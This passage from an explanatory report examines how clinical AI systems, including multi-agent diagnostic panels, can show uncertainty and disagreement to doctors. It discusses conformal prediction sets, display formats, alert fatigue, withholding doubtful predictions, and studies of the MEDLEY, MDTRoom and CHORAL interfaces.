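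Much of that gain came from dropping the hard questions. Of the 334 that remained, 294 asked only about the type of scan, the plane or the organ. On questions about abnormalities, the accuracy of a second model, GPT-4.1, fell slightly after filtering, from 12.8 to 9.7 percent. The filter also let through consistent mistakes. In one example, GPT-4o gave the same wrong description of a scan all 15 times, which counted as perfect certainty.

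### Signals fail where the models fail

Uncertainty signals are often weakest on the cases a model handles badly, where they would be most valuable. Fazla and colleagues split the results for their most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by type of image. The signals worked best on MRI scans, where the model answered 69 percent of questions correctly. On endoscopy and tissue images, where it answered about a third correctly, no signal had an AUROC above about 60, and the calibration error was around 40 points. But one small model showed roughly the reverse pattern for one of the signals.

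The team then replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, depending on the model, but uncertainty rarely rose to match. The models picked a wrong option about as confidently as they had picked the right one. A panel can face the same problem when none of its agents has thought of the patient's actual illness.

Uncertainty on the original question partly predicted which correct answers would later change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best AUROC was 80 when the "none" option was added to the existing options and 65 when it replaced the correct answer. Fazla and colleagues consider this prediction too weak to rely on for individual answers.

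Agreement among repeated answers is also a poor guide to accuracy on problems that need flexible thinking. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that even the best models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident by this measure and got many of the problems wrong.

### Asking another model

A second model can read the case and grade the first model's proposed answer with a score or a verdict. The risk is that both models make the same error.

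The closest medical test, *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), compared 14 automatic scores for X-ray reports with the judgments of two radiologists. Google's MedGemma model wrote ten reports for each of 97 patients. The radiologists checked every report against the images in 12 categories, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lung, and marked which categories mattered for that patient. A report was admissible if it was correct in every category that mattered, and 39.4 percent of the reports were admissible.

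The best automatic score, GREEN, uses a language model to count clinically significant errors. Its correlation with the radiologists' judgments was 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. The CheXbert score, which earlier projects had used to decide whether a report was acceptable, had a correlation of −0.13, no better than chance. Because automatic scores can range from fairly good to useless, each one has to be checked against expert judgments.

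All 14 scores, even GREEN, compare the AI's report with one already written by a human radiologist, which a new patient wouldn't have. Those human reports were also an imperfect standard, since the two radiologists judged 30 of the 97 inadmissible.

### Prediction sets

Instead of one diagnosis and a confidence figure, a system can return a list of diagnoses chosen so that the correct one is on it in, say, 90 percent of cases. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building such lists, called prediction sets. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows with 99 past cases:

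1. The hospital collects 99 cases with confirmed diagnoses that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each case, it takes the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. A score near 0 means the model favoured the right answer, and a score near 1 means it nearly ruled it out.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
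4. For a new patient, it calculates the same score for every possible diagnosis and keeps those at or below the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15 percent. If the model gives the invented patient a 70 percent chance of pneumonia, 20 percent of embolism and 10 percent of other illnesses, the set is "pneumonia or embolism". A patient with a clearer illness might get a set with only one diagnosis.

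If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score for the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90 percent chance of falling in the first 90. This is why the cut-off is the 90th score. In general, with n calibration cases and an acceptable error rate α, the cut-off is the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The method works even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, though poor probabilities make the sets larger.

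A panel could use each diagnosis's share of the first votes instead of a probability. With five agents, a share can take only six values, so the cut-off would be crude. If the true diagnosis received no votes in ten or more of the 99 cases, the 90th smallest score would be 1 and every set would contain every possible diagnosis.

### What 90 percent coverage leaves out

The 90 percent guarantee is an average over cases, not the chance that this patient's set contains the right diagnosis. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95 percent of 900 straightforward patients but only 45 percent of 100 difficult ones, they do so for 900 of the 1,000 overall. That meets the guarantee, even though the sets miss the diagnosis for more than half of the difficult patients. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that no method can guarantee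 coverage for each individual without assumptions about the data, and that some applied papers wrongly call these sets "personalized". A hospital can seek a separate guarantee for each group of patients, but it then needs more cases. If the patients change, for example because of a new outbreak, even the average may no longer hold.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that developers often present the guarantee as valid for samples of any size. That is true only if the hospital keeps recalibrating with fresh cases, but in practice it would recalibrate once or rarely. In their test on images of bowel tissue, with a 90 percent target, 19 percent of calibrations with ten cases produced sets that contained the correct answer less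 than 85 percent of the time. With 200 cases, shortfalls that large disappeared.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. With ten cases, the cut-off is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85 percent if all ten happen to come from the easiest 85 percent of cases, and the chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7 percent. With 99 cases, the chance of coverage below 85 percent is about 6 percent. Hospitals with few confirmed cases of a disease may be the most attracted by a guarantee for any sample size, but they are also the most likely to have coverage fall this far short.

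Another problem is that the guarantee covers only what the developers counted as correct. In their chest X-ray study, Kontogeorgis and colleagues built sets of whole reports, each meant to contain at least one acceptable report. They used CheXbert to decide what was acceptable in the calibration cases, then checked the sets against radiologists' judgments. The target was for 70 percent of sets to contain an acceptable report. One method achieved 67 to 68 percent by returning about five of the ten reports, and another achieved 75 to 76 percent by returning nearly all ten. With the first method, a radiologist would have to read about five reports for a two-in-three chance that at least one was acceptable, without knowing which.

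Calibrating on the radiologists' own judgments didn't solve this. The version of the first method that worked every time needed 8.6 reports on average. The second method built usable sets in only three to six of 100 attempts, depending on the version. These results come from one model and a small sample, but they suggest sets are more practical for a short list of diagnoses than for long documents.

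### What a doctor should do with a set

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of a prediction set is not fully defined. A calibrated probability has a clear use, at least for a doctor with no information beyond the model's output, who can test or treat if the chance of a clot is above the threshold. A prediction set doesn't show which of its items is likelier, so the doctor has to supply a rule for acting on it, and reasonable rules can conflict.

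Take the set "pneumonia or embolism" with 90 percent coverage. The doctor is considering blood thinners before the scan, and thinks they are worthwhile if the chance of a clot is above 30 percent. Three of the strategies that Hullman and colleagues describe lead to different reasoning:

- A doctor who already thought pneumonia four times as likely as a clot keeps that ratio and reserves 10 percent for illnesses outside the set. The chance of a clot is then 18 percent, and the doctor waits.
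- A doctor who treats the items in the set as equally likely puts the chance at 50 percent and gives the drug.
- A doctor who wants to avoid the worst outcome compares an untreated clot with a needless dose of blood thinners, and also gives the drug.

The first two doctors also misread the set, because the 90 percent is a long-run rate and not the probability for this patient. Someone who knew how often each illness had occurred with this exact set could do better than either doctor. A hospital could provide those frequencies by counting past cases, for example "of 60 patients with this set, nine had a clot", but most of the useful information would then come from the count rather than the set.

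There are still good reasons to show sets. A doctor who sees a single diagnosis marked "70%" may stop there, while a set shows that a second illness also fits the evidence. In the sepsis study, merely naming diuretics led more fellows to consider them. A set also narrows the search when a doctor has no time to think through dozens of possibilities. In earlier interviews cited by Hullman and colleagues, some clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. Guarding against the worst case often suits medicine, and for a doctor who wants to do that and has only the set, the provably best strategy is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

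A calibrated probability also has limits, because it is right only on average across patients with the same recorded data. A doctor who has just noticed a swollen calf that isn't in the record has information the model lacks, so the displayed probability is wrong for that doctor even if it is perfectly calibrated. Doctors may also use probabilities incorrectly. The most sensible screen probably shows the short list first, with a frequency beside each item, but this is an inference.

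### Choosing a format

The same uncertainty can appear on a screen in several ways:

| Format | On the invented patient's screen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 85% likely to be right | Looks exact, and seems to describe this patient |
| Frequency | Wrong in 30 of 200 similar cases | Depends on what counts as similar |
| Words | Probably pneumonia | Readers attach different numbers to the same word |
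| Colour | Amber | Hides where the designers drew the line |
| List of diagnoses | Pneumonia or pulmonary embolism | Doesn't show which is likelier |
| Refusal | Not able to say: recent surgery not recorded | Leaves the doctor without an answer |

Numbers are safer than words for expressing uncertainty. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites several studies in which people interpreted verbal probabilities less consistently than numerical ones. If a screen uses both, the number should come first, because readers then agree more closely on the meaning. The guidance also warns against phrases such as "more than 80%", which lead people to imagine extreme values. It advises against more precision than the evidence justifies, so "85%" is better than "84.7%".

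Clinicians may be more used to expressing uncertainty in words. In *A qualitative exploration of clinicians' strategies to communicate risks to patients*, clinicians said they described uncertainty to patients verbally, and none reported using confidence intervals. They preferred absolute risks to relative ones, and many regularly used pictures of groups of people. These findings are about how clinicians talk to patients, so they are only weak evidence of what clinicians can read themselves.

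Frequencies help most when readers would otherwise have to calculate the answer from percentages. Suppose a screen states that the system flags 80 percent of patients with a clot and 10 percent of those without, and that one patient in ten has a clot. Few readers would see at once how likely a flagged patient is to have a clot. In a group of 100 patients, the system flags eight of the ten with a clot and nine of the 90 without, so 8 of the 17 flagged patients have one. The European guidance reports that people, including doctors, are very poor at such deductions from percentages and much better with frequencies. It recommends stating the final frequency directly so that readers do not have to work it out.

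The display should show the actual counts. "Wrong in 2 of 10 similar cases" could summarize 40 errors in 200 cases, or it could mean the hospital has seen only ten such cases, which makes the rate far less certain. The display should also define "similar", for example as patients with the same main symptoms and the same first vote.

Pictures can show a range without making the reader calculate it. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error* compared five formats for reporting a patient's test score to Dutch and Norwegian clinicians. One was a quantile dot plot, in which each dot stands for an equal share of the probability. With very little instruction, it made clinicians' estimates of the probability that the patient had reached the diagnostic threshold modestly more accurate. Most clinicians overestimated this probability, yet the vast majority of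 their decisions were correct. The scores didn't come from AI, and a better estimate may not change a decision.

Colour is the quickest format to take in, but it gives the least information. If amber covers error rates from 10 to 30 percent, a prediction with a 10 percent error rate looks the same as one with a 30 percent rate. Green may also encourage automation bias. At least one trial has tested a traffic-light display of AI certainty with clinicians. Printing the error rate beside the colour would be a sensible precaution.

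An explicit "not able to say" is the most honest output when the system has no sound basis for an answer. *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting*, for example, describes models that return an "insufficient evidence" flag as well as a confidence figure. The experiment with missing correct options suggests that developers can't rely on the model alone to decide when to refuse, so the software should also refuse when past error rates are too high or there are too few comparable cases. It should also explain why, since a missing surgical history and an unfamiliar kind of patient call for different responses. But refusals can make the system less useful. In the study by Wienholt and colleagues, the stricter filter withheld GPT-4o's answers to 114 of the 125 questions about what was abnormal in an image, which are the questions a radiologist would most want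 answered.

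## What to show first and what to show on request

A complete screen would include the first and final votes, the agents that switched, the dissent card, a list of possible diagnoses and the error rate in past cases. Few doctors would have time to read it all. Large panels add even more to read. One system with more than 30 models produced 58 alternative diagnoses for one invented patient. At five seconds each, a doctor would need almost five minutes to read the list.

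The usual compromise is progressive disclosure, which shows a short summary first and the detail only on request. The psychiatrists who helped shape CHORAL wanted something similar. The hard part is choosing what goes in the summary, because a busy doctor may read nothing else.

### One answer or many

One argument for showing a single answer is that a recommendation improved decisions in the trauma experiment, while organized findings alone had no clear benefit. Another is that doctors have little time to judge between disagreeing agents. At the rate in the *Minority Sentinel* experiments, a doctor who read every dissent would have to reject three wrong ones for each right one.

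The alternative diagnoses may also be the weakest part of the models' output. Succi, whose team tested language models on clinical reasoning, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities open.

The argument for showing many answers is that the doctor may know something the panel doesn't. In the Doctronic sore-throat case, the doctor knew that the daughter had strep. Most doctors would think of strep unprompted, but with a rarer illness they might need to see its name before they connect it with something the patient told them. They can't make that connection if the software shows only its first choice. If it shows only "pneumonia", they also can't tell whether two agents suspected a clot or none did.

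The argument for showing several answers seems stronger when the alternatives include dangerous, treatable illnesses, because missing one would do far more harm than a few extra seconds of reading. Most other alternatives don't seem to justify showing more than one answer.

### How MEDLEY sorts the answers

Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026), in *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, propose a system that keeps every answer but doesn't show them all at once. More than 30 language models receive the same case and answer in parallel. They don't consult each other, so their answers are all first votes. Each model returns several possible diagnoses, and the software calculates the share of models that named each one. Karolinska Institutet's *MEDLEY*, the demonstration website, lists 31 models, which gives these groups:

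| Label | Share of models that named the diagnosis | Number out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 30% or more | 10 or more |
| Alternative | 10–29% | 4 to 9 |
| Minority | Under 10% | 1 to 3 |

A diagnosis counts the same whether a model put it first or last, and several diagnoses can be primary at once.

In Karolinska Institutet's interview *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi responds to the worry that 30 opinions would overwhelm a doctor by proposing a default view that shows only the consensus finding and a summary of the uncertainty. The doctor could open the alternative and minority diagnoses on request. The software would also show less when nearly all models agree and more when seeing the disagreement might help.

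MEDLEY is a proof of concept that Abtahi and colleagues ran on 12 synthetic cases, without patients or clinicians. They did not assess its accuracy or whether the default view works in practice. The share of models that gave the leading diagnosis ranged from 48 to 95 percent.

Those shares are a poor basis for deciding what to hide. In six of the 12 cases, the diagnosis listed as primary isn't the illness the case is named after. For the case called "Wilson's disease", for example, the primary diagnosis is post-traumatic stress disorder, with 90 percent agreement. All five cases with at least 85 percent agreement have such a mismatch. The paper doesn't explain the mismatches. Some of the listed diagnoses could be complications of the named illness, as when sarcoidosis leads to heart failure, and the table may contain mistakes. But if the case names are the right answers, the default view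 would have shown a wrong or incomplete diagnosis in the cases where it signalled the least uncertainty.

MEDLEY would also label each model with its origin, so that a doctor could give more weight to one trained on similar patients. Abtahi and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario in which only a regional model recognizes familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited illness. In their test case, however, European models mentioned the illness less often than American ones (2.0 against 5.6 mentions per model). The team also had to guess at the models' training data from facts such as country and release date. Labels based on such guesses are too unreliable for the first screen.

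### A dangerous diagnosis from 5 percent of models

Suppose 31 models consider the invented patient. Nearly all name pneumonia, and one or two (about 5 percent) name pulmonary embolism. MEDLEY would label the embolism a minority diagnosis and hide it by default. Because the models agree so strongly on pneumonia, the case would probably also qualify for the shortened view. The doctor would see "pneumonia" with a sign of low uncertainty and have no reason to look further. If the models had disagreed more, the fuller view might open, but the embolism could then be one entry in a list of dozens.

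The cut-offs measure how many models support a diagnosis and don't account for how dangerous it is. Whether to investigate depends on the chance of a clot and the threshold for testing, and the share of models doesn't give that chance. The display can hide a harmless illness at 5 percent with little harm to the patient, but it needs a different rule for a clot.

The cut-offs also don't suit smaller panels. In a panel of five, one agent is 20 percent, so the embolism would become an "alternative" and still be folded. In a panel of three, a lone dissenter's diagnosis would be "primary". In a panel of ten or fewer, no diagnosis could be a "minority" one, because a single agent makes up at least 10 percent.

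### When disagreement should interrupt the doctor

A threshold rule determines when the system shows a disagreement to the clinician unprompted instead of only on request. Abtahi and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future research. The simplest rule would interrupt whenever the first votes split. At the rates of disagreement that Nguyen Van and colleagues found on exam questions, this one system would interrupt a doctor who sees 20 patients a day between two and 12 times daily.

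Hospitals already have too many interruptions. People who see too many warnings tend to stop paying attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports 3.7 million interruptive alerts at one institution in the first half of 2023, or about 20,000 a day. Of the 1,500 types of alert, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode about 95 percent of alerts of those 11 types and 75 percent of the rest.

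Many of the overrides may have been correct. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that staff may override an alert because it is a duplicate or for a good clinical reason. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors and nurses received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found 92 percent clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75 percent fewer alerts.

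Staff who get used to dismissing alerts may dismiss the important ones too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses with fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and can't show that the alerts caused these differences. Most of this evidence concerns conventional hospital alerts, but doctors could easily develop the same habit with an AI panel whose dissents are usually wrong.

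Timing matters too. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A warning about a clot would probably be more useful when the doctor orders antibiotics, because that is when it could change the plan.

### Sorting by disagreement and urgency

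A more selective rule interrupts only when a disagreement concerns something urgent. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, designed one for DrAid, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays in Vietnamese hospitals. A second model would predict whether the radiologist will disagree with DrAid about each finding. The software would then sort the findings into four groups:

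| Group | Which findings | What the radiologist must do |
|---|---|---|
| Review required | Urgent, disagreement predicted | Answer yes or no before submitting the report |
| Quick access | Less urgent, disagreement predicted | Look, and add the finding if it is there |
| Automatic inclusion | AI sees it, agreement predicted | Nothing, but can remove it |
| Searchable | AI doesn't see it, agreement predicted | Nothing; the screen doesn't list it |

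The first group can include findings that the AI missed. In the researchers' example, a patient arrives after a car accident with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) that DrAid hasn't detected. The software predicts that the radiologist will disagree with DrAid, so it puts "pneumothorax" at the top of the list with yes and no buttons. It hides DrAid's answer, which might sway the radiologist. If the radiologist rejects an urgent AI prediction that the software rates as trustworthy, a second reader gets a neutral question about whether the patient has the condition.

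Sanchez and colleagues examined records for 9,775 patients and report that the AI and the radiologist disagreed at an average rate of 6.5 percent per finding, although the individual rates in their table average 5.3 percent. With 20 categories for each X-ray, the table implies about one disagreement per patient. In 27 percent of cases, the AI and the radiologist disagreed about whether the X-ray was normal. Nearly all the readings came from one radiologist, who could see the AI's predictions and may have disagreed less as a result.

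The researchers then estimated that the new design would reduce the radiologist's workload by 4.8 percent if the second model caught 80 percent of disagreements, raised a false alarm on 3 percent of the other findings, and sent 5 percent of urgent disagreements to a second reader. The saving depended heavily on the false alarm rate. At 1 percent, the estimated workload fell by almost 10 percent, and at 10 percent it rose by 12 percent.

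For example, if 65 of 1,000 predictions (6.5 percent) involved disagreement, the second model would correctly flag 52 of them. It would also raise about 28 wrong flags at a 3 percent false-alarm rate, or about 94 at a 10 percent rate. At the higher rate, nearly two-thirds of all flags would be wrong.

No radiologist used the new design. The second model was a simulation with preset error rates, and the researchers calculated workload from their own estimates of how much effort each click, search or look at the image takes. They did not measure whether reports became more accurate. Combining disagreement with urgency still seems sound, and a panel has an advantage because its first votes already show the disagreement, so the software only has to identify which diagnoses are urgent.

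### Withholding a doubtful answer

Software can also hide an answer that is probably wrong and leave the doctor to decide alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states, in a survey and not at the bedside. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and chose treatments. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, one group saw every AI prediction. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of 28 predictions that the researchers had selected because they were mostly wrong. For the illnesses behind those 28 predictions, the results were:

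| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed an illness the patient didn't have | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed an illness the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding bad predictions avoided most of the damage to accuracy, but clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments than without AI. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the 35 percent relative increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

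Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the illness was absent, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that they understood it. Or the illnesses with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily. Either problem could also arise when a screen hides a diagnosis until the clinician asks for it. The clinicians had to rate all three illnesses in every case, so being asked about an illness was not enough to keep them from missing it. When the AI can't estimate the chance of a clot, the screen should probably say so and explain how to check for one.

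Withholding predictions can also remove good advice. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency doctors who sometimes accepted an AI prediction, but only if it was more pessimistic than their own judgment. In discharge decisions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the doctors were better than a realistic AI model at judging who would return within 30 days. Their AUROC was 90.5 alone, 81.4 when they saw every prediction and 91.4 with the best method of withholding. In triage, where the AI was better than the doctors, their AUROC was 79.6 when they saw every prediction and only 78.4 with the best method of withholding.

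A hospital would therefore need to know whether its doctors or its panel do better on a given kind of case before it hides anything. The simulation also assumed that doctors who see no prediction decide as if the AI didn't exist, but the study by Jabbour and colleagues casts doubt on that.

### Three screens for the invented patient

The following three designs are untested illustrations, and the counts of past cases are invented. In all three, five agents consider the same patient, and the software chooses the layout based on their first votes.

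| | Unanimous panel | One dangerous dissent | Near-even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| First votes | 5 pneumonia | 4 pneumonia, 1 embolism | 3 pneumonia, 2 embolism |
| Final votes | 5 pneumonia | 5 pneumonia | 4 pneumonia, 1 embolism |
| Visible at once | Pneumonia. Both votes. Wrong in 12 of 240 similar cases. Embolism not assessed: check the calves and ask about recent surgery. | Pneumonia. Both votes. Wrong in 30 of 200 similar cases. One agent first answered embolism: "left calf swollen". A CT scan would settle it. | No clear answer: pneumonia or embolism. Both votes. The main finding for each. Pneumonia was right in 22 of 40 similar cases. A CT scan would settle it. |
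| Folded | Each agent's reasons and quotations | The rest of the dissent card and each agent's full reasons | Each agent's full reasons and the record of who switched |
| Before closing | Nothing | Choose one: calf examined, scan ordered, clot already ruled out, or clot unlikely (give a reason) | Enter a working diagnosis and a plan for the other one |

Doctors don't have to respond to the unanimous screen, because most unanimous answers are probably right and they would soon click a required button out of habit. The screen still shows an error rate, since agents can agree and be wrong. The hospital keeps a list of dangerous causes for each main symptom, and a line like the one about embolism appears when no agent has mentioned a cause on the list. Doctors could mistake "not assessed" for "absent", so the line also includes what to check.

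The second screen shows the name of the dangerous diagnosis and the finding behind it without the doctor having to expand anything, because the sepsis study suggests that naming an option can be enough to make a doctor consider it. The doctor must respond to the dissent but doesn't have to agree with it. The software asks for this response when the doctor orders treatment, but the antibiotics go through without it, since a patient with pneumonia shouldn't wait for a form. If the software used the final votes to choose the layout, the doctor would see the unanimous screen for this patient.

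The two diagnoses in the near-even split get equal space, because a headline of "pneumonia" would hide how uncertain that diagnosis is. Pneumonia was right in 55 percent of 40 similar cases, with a 95 percent interval of about 40 to 69 percent. MEDLEY's cut-offs would give a similar result, since diagnoses backed by 60 and 40 percent of the agents would both count as primary. The doctor can treat the pneumonia and order a scan. Asking for a working diagnosis makes the doctor commit to one, but whether that should happen before the doctor sees the panel's answers is a separate question.

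### If nobody opens the fold

With progressive disclosure, doctors may not read what they have to open. Abtahi expects them to expand the other diagnoses "typically for complex or ambiguous cases". But a doctor who sees a confident consensus may not know that the case is ambiguous, because the evidence of ambiguity is in the part they haven't opened. There are no data from MEDLEY on how often clinicians would open it. In about a third of decisions in the trauma experiment, participants moved on before the recommendation appeared, even though it required no click.

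The interface can open the fold automatically when a dissenting agent names a dangerous illness, as the second screen does. This requires a list of dangerous illnesses that fits the situation. Sanchez and colleagues note that a medical device on an X-ray is usually a minor finding, but becomes the main question when the doctor ordered the X-ray to check the device's position.

If severity were the only condition for showing a dissent first, a large panel would trigger it too often. Suppose each model has a 3 percent chance of naming embolism without good reason, independently of the others. With five models, at least one would do so for 14 percent of patients. With 31 models, it would happen for 61 percent. Requiring two models to name it would reduce that to 24 percent but could also hide a correct dissent from a single model. It might be better to also require the dissent to quote a finding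 from the record, as the swollen-calf argument does. That would filter out vague suggestions and give the doctor something to check.

The system could also require doctors to respond to an alert, but they may click the first button without reading. The review that cites the British study of nurses found that ranking alerts by severity, asking staff for a reason when they override a serious one, and using machine learning to suppress alerts had all proved feasible, but only at single sites. Clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted fewer alerts and the ability to customize them. A hospital could let clinicians choose how much detail to see but not let them switch off dissents that warn of danger.

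The software can also record whether doctors open the folded dissent. A hospital could leave the dissent open for a random half of patients with a four-to-one vote, then compare the two groups on how often doctors examined the calf, how many scans they ordered and how many of those scans found a clot.

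## Two interfaces built for clinicians and tested with them

MDTRoom (March 2026) and CHORAL (November 2026) are working interfaces that show how a group of agents reached its conclusion, whereas the three screens for the invented patient are only sketches. MDTRoom is for debates about rare diseases, and CHORAL is for psychiatry. Interviews shaped both designs. Clinicians then compared each interface with a plainer alternative and gave ratings on a seven-point scale. Neither paper reports whether its interface led to more correct decisions.

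### Following a debate in MDTRoom

An MDTRoom session starts with the clinician describing the patient in ordinary prose. A language model sorts the description into symptoms, lab results, imaging and so on, and the clinician corrects the list. The clinician also picks the specialist agents, so there is no doubt about which specialties are on the panel. The main screen then has three parts:

- **Patient findings.** Small coloured badges on each finding show which agents relied on it and for which diagnosis. If two agents use the same finding to support different diagnoses, it gets a "Conflict" badge, which changes to "Resolved" once the disagreement ends.
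- **The debate.** A timeline has one card per round, with a bar that shows how the agents' support divides among the diagnoses. Clicking a card brings back that round. Below the timeline, each agent has an opinion card with its current diagnosis, the number of findings it cited and whether it has switched since the last round. Between rounds, a strip lists all the switches. An optional flow diagram traces every agent's opinion from start to finish.
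- **Conflicts.** A list separates active disagreements from resolved ones. Each entry names the agents and the competing diagnoses. Its buttons highlight the disputed findings, compare how the agents used the evidence, or ask the agents to reconsider.

The clinician can also select a finding, write an instruction about it and send it to particular agents. The agents' revised answers appear as a new round, and the earlier rounds stay available.

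For the invented patient, this timeline would keep the first vote visible. Its first bar would be four-fifths pneumonia and one-fifth embolism, the second would be all pneumonia, and the strip between them would show that agent 5 had switched.

The conflict list would be less helpful. Once agent 5 switched, the dispute would move to the resolved group even though nobody had examined the calf. That group exists partly so that clinicians don't have to review settled matters again. Dissenting agents often switch even when they are right, so "agents now agree" would be a more accurate label than "resolved". The swollen calf might not get a "Conflict" badge either, because only one agent had used that finding.

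### How 12 participants rated MDTRoom

Kuai and colleagues compared MDTRoom with a plain transcript. Twelve participants each worked through two rare-disease cases, one with each interface, and the team balanced the order and which case went with which interface. Both interfaces used the same model and agents. The transcript interface put the patient's data and the agents' replies into one long text, and participants could type responses but not direct them to a single agent. The agents debated live in each session, so participants with the same case may have read different arguments.

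The table shows the average ratings for eight of the 16 questions. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two interfaces were equivalent.

| Question | MDTRoom | Transcript | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow how agents' opinions changed | 6.17 | 3.75 | below 0.001 |
| Understood how agents used evidence | 5.83 | 3.92 | 0.003 |
| Could see why conflicts arose and which remained | 5.58 | 3.25 | 0.004 |
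| Could correct one agent without restarting | 5.83 | 3.67 | 0.004 |
| Understood the overall reasoning | 5.33 | 4.75 | 0.250 |
| Felt confident in the diagnosis | 5.67 | 5.42 | 0.531 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 3.83 | 5.42 | 0.015 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 1.58 | 2.83 | 0.016 |

All 12 participants preferred MDTRoom. Some of its advantage came from the test's design, since the transcript version had no tool for correcting a single agent. The ratings for conflicts and changes of opinion are more informative, because participants could also have found that information by reading the transcript closely.

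With 16 questions, one or two differences could look significant by chance. Kuai and colleagues don't report a correction for this. With the correction that CHORAL's team used, eight of the ten differences they reported as significant would remain so, including those for conflicts and mental demand. The other two concern whether participants could intervene in time and whether they could see the effect of intervening.

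Overall understanding and confidence did not differ significantly, although a test with 12 people would detect only large differences. Average confidence could stay the same even with a good display of disagreement, which should make clinicians more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. The team would have had to score the diagnoses to check whether this happened.

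Participants also rated nine parts of the interface. The patient findings panel and the tool for correcting agents scored highest, at 6.25 each, and the conflict list scored 6.00. The flow diagram of changing opinions scored lowest, at 4.50, with individual scores from 1 to 7. Several participants found it useful for seeing whether the agents were converging, but cluttered when there were many diagnoses. Clinicians may want to know which agents switched, but a line of text would probably show this better than a diagram.

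The interviews suggest that the badges changed how people read. With the transcript, participants read the agents' arguments first and then looked for the data behind them. Nine of the 12 said that with MDTRoom they began with the findings, especially the disputed ones, and judged them before reading the agents' interpretations. Six said the conflict marks drew their attention to unusual findings they might have overlooked. One named a bone marrow biopsy and an antibody test as the disputed results that made the case hard. The fellows in the sepsis study reacted similarly to the conflicting flag about heart-valve disease.

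Other habits carry more risk. Seven participants came to the debate with a diagnosis in mind and opened the cards of agents that agreed or disagreed with it. Reading the cards that disagree is a useful check, but a hurried clinician could easily open only those that agree. After one participant gave an agent her own interpretation of a disputed finding, the agent's reasoning became stronger and she became more confident. But an agent that builds on a clinician's interpretation doesn't provide independent support for it. An interface that lets clinicians instruct agents should mark every answer given after an instruction.

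The 12 participants were aged 20 to 46, and ten were 27 or younger. They came from varied fields, including urology, ophthalmology, dentistry and traditional Chinese medicine. One was a 21-year-old with three years of "experience", so the reported years of experience probably include years of study. Senior doctors might find the transcript less tiring, or have less patience with three panels. Kuai and colleagues expect that clinicians with routine cases would often prefer a short recommendation to a debate.

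### How CHORAL turns four assessments into one

CHORAL estimates whether a patient's depression, anxiety, stress and sleep problems will be high or low in about two weeks. One agent first summarizes the last seven days of phone data and questionnaires, and compares them with the previous 28 days and with the patient's longer history. The other agents then work from this summary:

1. A separate agent assesses each of the four problems and lists the evidence for and against its assessment.
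2. Each of the four can request one further search of the patient's data and update its assessment. Questions that only the patient can answer go to the clinician.
3. A lead agent, which Koh and colleagues call the orchestrator, combines the four assessments into a draft.
4. Each specialist agent checks the draft's claims about its own area, and confirms, qualifies or rejects them.
5. The lead agent revises the draft. The review and revision can repeat for up to three rounds.

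The dashboard opens with recent changes, the main concerns and points for follow-up. The clinician can ask to see each agent's original assessment, the first draft, and the review of each claim with the evidence for and against it.

CHORAL's four specialist agents each answer a different question, so there is no vote to display. Its screen shows disagreements between a specialist agent and the draft meant to represent that agent's assessment. For example, the depression agent might flag that the draft plays down a fall in activity. This design targets the suppression of minority views that the audit of false consensus found.

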